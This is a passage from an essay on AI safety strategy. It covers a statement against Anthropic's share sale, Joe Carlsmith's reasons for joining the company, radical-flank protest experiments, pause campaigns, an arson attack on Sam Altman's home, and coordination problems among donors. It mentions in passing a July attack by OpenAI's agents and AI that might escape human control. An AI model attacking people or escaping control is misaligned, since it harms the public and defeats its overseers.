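On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such systems could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signers include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. These two almost certainly want different things from Anthropic, so we can infer little from their agreement about what the company should do instead.

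Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* gives some of the facts behind the charges. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. In its filing for the sale, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible advantage over competitors. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

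Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It had answered parts of the charge before. In September, a spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years. Anthropic also announced the February change to its pledges and explained it at length, so the statement's claim that it "quietly" weakened them doesn't fit that change well. The charge of racing is harder to answer because the company's case for itself depends on staying near the front of AI development.

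Safety researchers probably make Anthropic look more trustworthy, but it also attracts investors by selling products that people want. Nobody can say how much of the $81.3 billion invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to a less cautious rival. If most of it would have, the company's reputation mostly moved money between competitors, but if much of it would have stayed out of AI, that reputation sped up the race.

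The companies have also silenced critics directly. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and forbade them to mention the agreements. Owning shares in a company can also discourage people from criticising it, even without a contract. But working at a company may make someone a more effective critic or regulator later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the influential forecast AI 2027, and Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

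### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) why he was joining a company that he thought had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how AI might go wrong. His new job was to help write the document that sets out Claude's character and how it should behave.

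He thought that his background suited him to the work and that he would learn how AI companies operate. He acknowledged the obvious objection that the main danger may be AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written. He still expected the document's content to matter, partly because a model could do great harm while following badly chosen instructions, and partly because the document might affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

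Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build it. He still judged that Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, because he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without the company. He acknowledged that this test has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise, and that it can mislead if the company has drawn too much talent from other places.

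He also argued that someone can do good at a company that does harm. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of net harm, and a new employee makes it 0.02% more effective. That adds 0.2 units of harm. If her own safety work does 0.5 units of good, the result is

0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

If it does only 0.1, the result is −0.1. Carlsmith left open whether a duty might forbid the job even when the result is positive, though he thought at least some people he knew were right to do such work.

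He took several complaints about Anthropic seriously. Some early investors had apparently understood that it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. It had once used secret non-disparagement agreements, and its researchers had helped to speed up AI. He was also wary of any argument for working there that relied on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. Three months after he started, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which supports his caution. But he didn't think it should shut down, because some rivals would carry on anyway.

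To protect his independence, he and Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

One reader replied that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not taking the job. The same reader thought he had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the company by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another thought he just gave the arguments different weights. Others asked what would have to happen before Anthropic should leave the race, and whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Critics also objected to Carlsmith accepting shares, since a decision to stop training could cost him a lot of money. He accepted the shares for now and promised to keep the question open.

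The treaty objection is the strongest of these. Carlsmith compared a world with Anthropic to one without it, and compared taking the job there to doing nothing harmful, but he chose not to publish his comparison with other work he might have done. His post makes a reasonable case that the job does some good, but without that last comparison it can't show that he would have done less good outside the company.

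### Researchers, advisers and founders

80,000 Hours now recommends considering safety research, information security and some governance posts at AI companies. It tells people to avoid most other roles, including work on more capable models, fundraising and sales, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. For example, protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, but improving that company's communications is not. 80,000 Hours also advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

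It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the next candidate would probably do less harm. The main review dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover the events of 2026. More recently, 80,000 Hours has told people already at these companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear.

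Working with AI companies as a whole remains in situation 4, because informed people hold definite and opposed views about it. Specific kinds of work are easier to judge. Most safety and security jobs seem to be in situation 1, where harm is possible but the expected value is positive, provided the person would actually leave if the work changed. One employee speeds up AI development only a little, and some of the research needs access that only a company can give. Someone who accepts Wei Dai's argument that solving visible problems leads companies to release dangerous systems sooner will still put some of these jobs in situation 2.

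Outside evaluators and advisers have a somewhat better case. They do less to speed up a company, and they can publish findings that embarrass it, as METR did. But the company controls their access. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, though OpenAI says it is committed to working with outside assessors. If evaluators soften their findings to keep their access, they lend the company credibility without really checking it. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, took a role between insider and outsider in September 2026. He joined the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit while warning that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported the move.

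Founding a company is much harder to defend in advance. If a new company brought dangerous AI forward by three months, it would add half a percentage point of risk, or 1 chance in 200, under the earlier assumption of 2 percentage points a year. Its safety research, its example to rivals and its influence on governments would have to outweigh that. After more than a decade, people still disagree about whether DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have done more good than harm, and reasonable estimates of their net effect range from well below zero to well above it, which is situation 3. A researcher who decides that she made a mistake can resign and take her future work elsewhere, but a company whose founder resigns keeps its models, staff and investors.

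## Do public advocacy and pause campaigns help or harm the rest of the field?

Someone who would never join a march may still want other people to march, because a campaign can change how well everyone else's work goes. Suppose a policy institute asks a senator to support independent testing of AI models. If a crowd outside his office demands that all AI development stop, the institute's request looks modest, and granting it may be the easiest way to calm angry voters. But he may instead decide that the institute and the crowd belong to the same movement, and stop returning the institute's calls.

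A flank effect is a change that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. Herbert Haines introduced the term in a 1984 study of American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support*, he found that white donors gave moderate black organisations more money as more radical ones appeared.

A positive flank effect might come from contrast. Someone with a petition seems reasonable next to someone who blocks a motorway, and people find it easier to identify with the petitioner. A negative flank effect might come from guilt by association, if people who dislike the blockade come to distrust everyone with the same cause. A movement's opponents can encourage this by treating all its groups as one.

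### Experiments with animal rights and climate groups

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the two possibilities on 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each person read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics: blocking traffic, pouring animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Average support for the second group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics, and 5.01 among those who had read about the marches.

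A second experiment had 1,656 participants and involved two climate groups, the second of which was always peaceful. Support for the second group averaged 73 out of 100 when the first group damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, compared with 69 when both groups were peaceful.

These effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations each. If you picked one person at random from each half of either experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals themselves fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss four times as large as the moderates' gain. The movement benefits overall only if the moderates' popularity matters about four times as much as the radicals', which could be true if the moderates are the ones who negotiate laws. Support for the wider cause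 didn't change in either experiment.

Both experiments compared a radical first group with a peaceful first group, so they don't show whether moderates are better off with radicals than with no other group. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a contrast easier to find.

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent most of a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Ostarek and colleagues published the study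 in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

The share of the public supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people. Most of that rise probably had another cause, because a United Nations climate conference began in the same week. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth. The flank effect therefore accounts for about

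0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of a total rise of 0.06, or a third. Even that third is a correlation. Somebody who became more interested in the climate that week might have noticed the protesters and warmed to Friends of the Earth for the same reason.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. Among people who initially had little sympathy for Friends of the Earth, there was a weak trend towards less support. Moderate groups can therefore become more popular without support growing for the laws they want.

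The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, is also the most discouraging. A representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, with a control group for comparison. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the losses were larger for more extreme actions. The extreme protests did not benefit a more moderate climate group.

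German results fall in between. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people a news report about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park or blocked the street beside it. Support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the demonstration and 5.9 for the blockade. The blockade did not change support for their demands or feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar pattern in studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which protests reduced support for the activists but not for climate action.

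*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) had reported more damage. In all six experiments, extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them, and in five they also reduced support for the cause. Two of the three researchers later found the benefit to moderates, so the two results don't come from opposing groups.

People's own accounts of how protests affect them are weak evidence of whether protests help or harm a cause. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive protests lowered their support for efforts against climate change, and 13% said they raised it. Yet when the researchers reminded some respondents of the protests, their beliefs about climate change didn't shift. People annoyed by a blockade may say they support the cause less when only their opinion of the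 protesters has changed.

The French experiment is harder to dismiss because it compared people who read about a protest with people who didn't, and its sample was large and representative. The German one used volunteers who leaned left, two thirds of them men. I expect disruption to reduce support for a cause somewhat in most places, and to help moderates only sometimes.

Radicals can help moderates when the moderates openly disagree with them. In *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports different results for two protests. In one experiment the moderates gained support, while in the other the main effect was that the radicals lost support.

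### After a riot

In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates gained support even though the radicals threw stones, but a real riot in Barcelona had the opposite effect. Four days of rioting broke out there during a face-to-face survey, and people associated the riot with the 15 May Movement, a Spanish protest movement that had been largely peaceful. *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) compared the answers from before and after the riot began. Support for the whole movement fell by 12 points, according to Peace Science Digest's *Movement Violence Can Lead to a Decline in Public Support*. The loss came from opponents, people with no strong view and weak supporters, and the last two groups are the ones a movement most needs to win over.

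The two findings may fit together. In the experiments, the peaceful group had its own name and description, while in Barcelona people judged the movement as a whole, even though most of it was peaceful. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen also concludes that a negative flank effect is more likely when radicals use violence. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, radicals can help moderates without being popular, but only if the public finds the radicals' concerns understandable and their actions morally acceptable.

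### Does any of this apply to AI?

Most pause campaigns combine a radical demand with ordinary tactics. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most capable models, and pursues this through marches, petitions and lobbying. Simpson and colleagues varied demands and tactics separately, and found that radical tactics changed support for moderate groups but radical demands had no reliable effect. For example, a climate group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year did not reliably increase support for a moderate group unless it also damaged property. If the same is true of AI advocacy, a lawful pause campaign will neither make a policy institute look much more reasonable nor do much to discredit it.

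The public also has to know who the moderates are. Most British people have heard of Friends of the Earth, but few people anywhere could name an AI policy institute. Social Change Lab thinks the benefit may be greatest in large movements with clearly distinct groups, and AI safety isn't yet that kind of movement. If an AI protest turned violent, the public would probably respond as people did in Barcelona, by judging everyone who worries about AI.

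A policy institute may care less about its popularity than about whether officials will talk to it, and none of these experiments tested officials. Protests may make some officials more willing to work with a moderate group and lead others to avoid the whole subject. Views on AI are also newer than views on the climate, so a striking protest might change them more, in either direction.

### From a few dozen to a few hundred

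For most of its history, the AI safety field avoided mass campaigning. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" of jobs in companies, government and think tanks, and quotes a Social Change Lab report that found that most advocacy was slow and disconnected from the public. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says that people in the field worried about being taken seriously.

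That changed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. They also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama.

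A month earlier, Guido Reichstadter had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted 30 days. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after he fainted, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). One critic, in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, predicted that the Anthropic strike would only attract attention from people in effective altruism and neighbouring circles who already agreed. Newspapers covered the strikes, so they reached a somewhat wider audience, but Anthropic carried on with its work.

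Hunger strikes may provoke less hostility than blockades. Joly and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used demonstrations or hunger strikes, while blockades and sit-ins made no clear difference. A hunger strike mostly endangers the person fasting. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

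The marches have grown from a very low base. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. The next large one, in February 2026, drew about 300, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that nearly 200 people marched between AI companies in San Francisco the following month and asked Dario Amodei to commit publicly to pausing. Hundreds marched in London again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

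Amodei backed a slowdown six months after 200 people marched in San Francisco. But the July attack by OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation are more likely causes than the march.

PauseAI's recruitment also followed the news. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that after the July attack, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, and that they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. At least in those months, PauseAI recruited people whom events had already alarmed. This makes it hard to credit PauseAI with changing many minds, but it is a reason to have such a group in place beforehand, since those 681 people would otherwise have had to start their own or do nothing.

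A few groups go beyond marching. Stop AI, an American group, favours civil disobedience. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members in Britain, interrupts industry events. In one case two members unfurled a banner at a dinner where an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking, while a third filmed. The activists kept shouting as people wrestled them out of the door. The protest was mild by the standards of the climate movement.

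Pho notes that most of these campaigners are reluctant to take drastic measures, even though they think the danger is urgent. Their restraint is consistent with their fear, though to an outsider it can look as if they don't believe their own warnings. Somebody who expects a disaster has good reason to avoid acts that would turn people against preventing it.

### Threats and an attack

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, where some employees were working on safety. It did so after a person once associated with Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Raw Story's *Molotov cocktail thrown at home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

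On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and there was gunfire at the house within the next few days. The authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026). Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

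Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they thought ambiguous. It also says he held no role in the group, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack, and PauseAI banned him. In Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute says that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate.

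PauseAI and Stop AI still faced guilt by association, although neither had ever counted the suspect as a member. Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist, and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported on the questions both groups faced. Nobody seems to have measured whether quieter organisations also lost support. Public worry about AI was still high that autumn, but this is weak evidence of what officials thought in April.

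PauseAI argues that campaigns like its own make such attacks less likely, because without an organised, peaceful movement frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but a campaign may also increase the number of frightened people. If it doubles that number, it has to cut the share who turn violent by more than half to reduce violence. Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful group and even received a warning from it, but one case can't show how many other people such groups have calmed down.

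People who promote AI as inevitable and disruptive also frighten the public, and that source of fear would remain even if the field's campaigners all went quiet. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) partly blame these promoters for anti-tech extremism, because their message can make others desperate.

### A worried public and a divided Congress

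*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think development is too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, conducted by Quinnipiac in September, the month of Coxon's warning, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

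Campaigners can't take much credit for these figures. People also worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and what AI does to their children, and they had heard alarming news from the companies themselves. No survey has separated the effect of a few hundred marchers from these other influences.

Most people already agree with the campaigners, which limits what campaigns can add by persuasion, but campaigns could still make the issue matter more to people. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* pointed out that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, even though Americans already viewed AI unfavourably. Politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote. A campaign that persuaded nobody but led 5% of worried people to call their representatives might achieve more than one that made another 5% of the public slightly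 worried.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable models: Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is the closest any of the three comes to what pause campaigns want. None is law, and there is no good evidence that protests produced them.

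Donors are now funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Some people fear that loud campaigns provoke organised opposition like Leading the Future. The hunger strikes and the October statement can't have provoked it, because it started before them, but earlier advocacy and state bills may have.

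### Losing one party while winning the country

The most serious worry about lawful campaigns is that they could attach AI safety to one side in politics. An increase in overall support can hide this. Suppose two parties of equal size start out with the same view of a bill, and a campaign then appeals strongly to one of them and irritates the other:

| Support for the bill | Party A | Party B | Everyone |
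|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| After the campaign | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The campaign has raised national support by five points. But if Party B controls the legislature, and its leaders allow votes only on bills that most of their party supports, the campaign has also ended the bill's chance of passing.

Social Change Lab found slight polarisation around the M25 protests, where people already sympathetic to the cause became slightly more so and sceptics became slightly less sympathetic. Polarisation isn't inevitable, though, since Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats in how radicals affected their support for moderates. American opinion on the speed of AI development doesn't yet divide by party. Support in Congress is less evenly spread across the parties. Schiff and Trahan are both Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one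 Republican backer.

Whom a campaign recruits could affect whether it helps or harms the rest of the field. At the February march in London, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, welcomed people concerned about labour, art, democracy and human dignity as well as safety. One founder of Pull the Plug had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. A coalition like this can draw a crowd sooner than people who worry only about extinction, but it may also persuade conservatives that AI safety is another left-wing cause. The October 2025 statement made a single narrow demand and drew signers as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice. It is a better model for anyone who wants a bill to survive a change of government, though signing a statement takes much less commitment than marching.

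Campaigners reply that silence does harm too. PauseAI says that expert agreement and public worry have existed for some time without producing binding rules, because officials act when citizens organise. Campaigners seem right, at least, that the field can't keep AI risk out of politics by staying quiet. After the events of 2026, the public will hear about it from resigning employees, company executives, opponents of data centres and, occasionally, people who carry out petrol bomb attacks. If nobody in the field speaks in public, people who know less about the risks will decide what the public demands. But this argument supports careful public advocacy in general, and doesn't show that demanding a pause is better than demanding tests or liability.

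### Marches, blockades and attacks

Violence belongs in situation 2, where expected value is negative. The most favorable evidence for it is an experiment in which moderates gained a few points after imaginary radicals threw stones at cars. But in a real case, a whole movement lost 12 points. Violence would also endanger people who work at AI companies, including the field's own members, and governments would probably respond by treating everyone in the movement as a threat. It would be wrong even if it worked, and nobody in the field should want someone else to do it.

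Nonviolent disruption falls under situation 3. In the experiments, moderates gained slightly in the United States and not at all in Germany or France, and only the French experiment showed a clear loss for the policies themselves. Since these experiments all concern other causes, a blockade outside an AI company could be anywhere from somewhat helpful to somewhat harmful, and there is no reason to pick a point within that range. Interrupting a dinner would probably have a smaller effect in either direction.

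There is little evidence that lawful advocacy, such as marches, petitions and public statements, harms the rest of the field. Considering only these side effects, I would put it in situation 1. It could polarise the issue, but its effect on other people's work is likely small and probably good, because it gives worried people something to do and gives officials a reason to listen to moderates.

A pause campaign also has to be judged on whether a pause would be good. People who support one only to make testing laws look moderate are assuming that it will fail, but protest movements sometimes succeed. *Go mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for lessons in the campaigns against genetically modified crops. In Europe, those campaigns came before a real halt, from 1998 to 2004, when the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops.

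Suppose that a pause campaign raises the chance of a good testing law, worth 20 units, by 5 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the chance of a badly designed pause, which leaves a hardware overhang and does 60 units of harm, by 1 percentage point. Its expected value is

0.05 × 20 − 0.01 × 60 = +0.4.

If it raises the chance of the bad pause by 2 points instead, the result is

0.05 × 20 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.2.

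Somebody who thinks a pause would give safety research more time would enter the second term as a large gain, and both results would be positive. So pause campaigns remain in situation 4. People disagree mostly about what a pause would do, and they can't learn that from experiments on protest.

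## How could a field with no central authority keep such a mix?

Even if the field should keep some people on lab engagement and others on pause campaigns, nobody has the power to assign them. People choose their own jobs and funders choose their own grants, so the mix can turn out badly even when each choice is sensible.

### Nobody can rebalance the mix

In the earlier invented figures, lab engagement and a pause campaign hedge each other only if each gets more than a third of the effort. Suppose the field has 100 people, with 80 at companies and 20 in campaigns. This mix does 40 units of harm in the worst case. Each person who leaves a company for a campaign reduces that harm by 3 units, so the mix becomes safe once 14 people have moved. If 50 move, too few remain at the companies and the mix is unsafe again.

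An owner could order exactly 14 moves. In the field, each person must decide whether to move without knowing what the others will do, and anyone who moves gives up a career for an improvement she will never notice.

A dominant funder can rebalance the part of the field it pays for, but its mistakes then affect that whole part. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder in 2023 was Coefficient Giving, would prefer the money to come from more sources.

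### Everyone waits for someone else

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that AI policy organisations left a large gap, because they worried about staying respectable while most policymakers had never heard that AI might cause human extinction. A group with a reputation to protect can reasonably leave the blunt warning to others, but if every group does so, nobody gives it. Alfour has an interest in this diagnosis, since he started a plan at the campaign group ControlAI to warn lawmakers about superintelligence.

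Donors can leave gaps in the same way. Suppose filling a gap is worth 10 units to every donor who cares about it, but takes 5 units of money and effort from whoever fills it. A donor is undecided between acting and waiting only if there is a 50% chance that nobody else will act. In the equilibrium where all donors follow the same rule, two donors each act half the time, so the gap stays open 25% of the time. With ten donors, each acts only about 7% of the time, and the gap stays open 46% of the time. A larger group is therefore less likely to do something burdensome that everyone favours, whereas the unilateralist's curse makes a larger group more likely to do something easy that one person favours.

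80,000 Hours recommends a "fair share" rule to its main donors. A donor who finds a promising project offers to cover part of its costs in proportion to her yearly giving, up to half the budget. The rule requires several donors to agree that the project is good, so it works better for a neglected research group than for a disputed protest.

### Who remains when the careful leave

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two of his colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger and stayed. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks said he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped to make such an outcome less likely.

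Suppose ten people advise a company on whether to train a more powerful model, and six of them have doubts. Three of the doubters resign, and the company replaces them with confident people, because worried people are less likely to apply. The group was six to four against training and is now seven to three in favour, although nothing about the model has changed. The new staff may also own shares that gain value if training goes ahead.

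Campaigns can lose their careful people too. If everyone who fears a public backlash refuses to organise protests, the people who fear it least will organise them.

### One group's scandal

Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, gave money to effective altruist causes and American political candidates. In a discussion under Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), one commenter recalls a representative saying in early 2022 that Bankman-Fried would fund enough candidates for AI safety advocates to dictate federal policy. Another, who was involved in policy at the time, calls this a caricature and says the work began before Bankman-Fried supported it. But he blames Bankman-Fried's downfall for most of the field's political inactivity between 2022 and 2024. These are personal recollections, but they show how one donor's crime could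 set back people who had no part in it.

80,000 Hours warned in 2017 that a scandal was perhaps the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a major setback. An ordinary embarrassment matters less in a larger movement, because each person is a smaller part of it, but a shocking story spreads even if the person was unrepresentative of the movement. If each of 300 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a scandal in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 3%, and with 3,000 people it is about 26%.

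### Working against each other

In 80,000 Hours' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, they go free and share $1 million. If only one informs on the other, he goes free with all the money and his partner gets ten years in prison. If both inform, each gets five years. Each robber does better by informing whatever his partner does. If his partner stays silent, he gets the whole million instead of half, and if his partner informs, he gets five years instead of ten. So both inform and go to prison, although both could have gone free.

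The robbers are selfish, but people with the same unselfish values can fall into the same trap. Greaves and colleagues imagine Thomas and Lél, who want to meet for lunch and both prefer curry to pizza. Their relationships with the restaurant owners are complicated. Thomas believes that great happiness would follow if he went for pizza alone, and great suffering if Lél did. Lél believes the reverse. Here is how each rates the four possible results:

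| | Thomas goes for curry | Thomas goes for pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Lél goes for curry | Good for both | Thomas: best; Lél: worst |
| Lél goes for pizza | Thomas: worst; Lél: best | OK for both |

If Thomas expects Lél to go for curry, he thinks he can get the best result by going for pizza. If he expects Lél to go for pizza, he thinks going for pizza too will prevent the worst result. Lél reasons the same way, so they meet for pizza, although both would rather have met for curry. Neither is selfish, and they agree about which outcomes are good and disagree only about what would happen.

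The two donors described earlier face this dilemma. Each funds a favourite strategy that the other thinks is harmful, although both would rather they both funded security research. If only one switched, that donor would value the total at −3 and the other would value it at 5. So neither switches, and their donations counteract each other.

People in the field disagree about facts of this kind. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says that some people she knows treat the public as a wild force that is dangerous to awaken, while she thinks involving the public is fairly safe. She also thinks that if humanity stopped developing AI, the pause would probably not last extremely long. Someone who shares her values but doubts both claims could spend a year persuading politicians to abandon positions she had convinced them to take.

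### Two camps or two plans

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, thought the field should be more open about its divisions. In an October 2025 post, he sorted it into Camp A, whose members want their own company or country to build superintelligence first and safely, and Camp B, whose members want nobody to race towards it. Heads of AI companies and their critics had both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, but when he offered the 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of the leading American companies, none signed. He thought most people, including top decision-makers, wrongly saw only a choice between being for AI and against it.

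One commenter agreed that the distinction was real but worried that asking people to pick a side would harden the groups and leave less room for nuanced views. Another proposed a third group of people who are unsure which approach will work and want both to have enough resources. A critic called this group fake because he thought hardly anyone who claimed to belong to it acted that way. A defender of the post replied that the old alliance had hidden a disagreement about whether to do something that could kill everyone.

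*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes plans instead of camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go well if the race continues. Someone who works on one can welcome the other as a backup. The reply adds that Plan 2 seems to get far more money, so even people who find it more promising might do more good by supporting Plan 1. For example, suppose Plan 2 is twice as promising but has nine times the funding, and that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a plan's existing funding. An extra dollar would then do 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 times as much good on Plan 1.

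The reply also explains how talk of sides could create factions. Some people want their company to win for status, and have persuaded themselves that this is safest. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often work alongside them and may pick up their reluctance to support a ban. If everyone has to choose a side, the sincere supporters will move closer to these colleagues and further from the people who want to stop the race.

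One commenter objected that the plans conflict, because somebody who isn't trying to stop the race has reason to want the most careful company to go faster. This seems right for some choices, but a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities helps both plans.

A year later the dispute moved to a choice where the two plans do conflict. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a global pause but objects to telling safety-minded companies to stop, and their staff to resign, regardless of what rivals do. He thinks this wrecks the backup plan for little or no gain. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that public resignations plainly work, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

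They may disagree partly because they have different estimates of humanity's chances without a pause. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity survives 90% of the time with one and 40% of the time without. The overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45%.

Now suppose that a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12%, but weakens safety work enough to cut survival without a pause from 40% to 38%. The total becomes

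0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.38 ≈ 44.2%,

so the resignations did harm. But if survival without a pause was only 10% to begin with, and the resignations cut it by the same proportion, to 9.5%, the total rises from 18% to about 19.2%.

### Planning for the whole group

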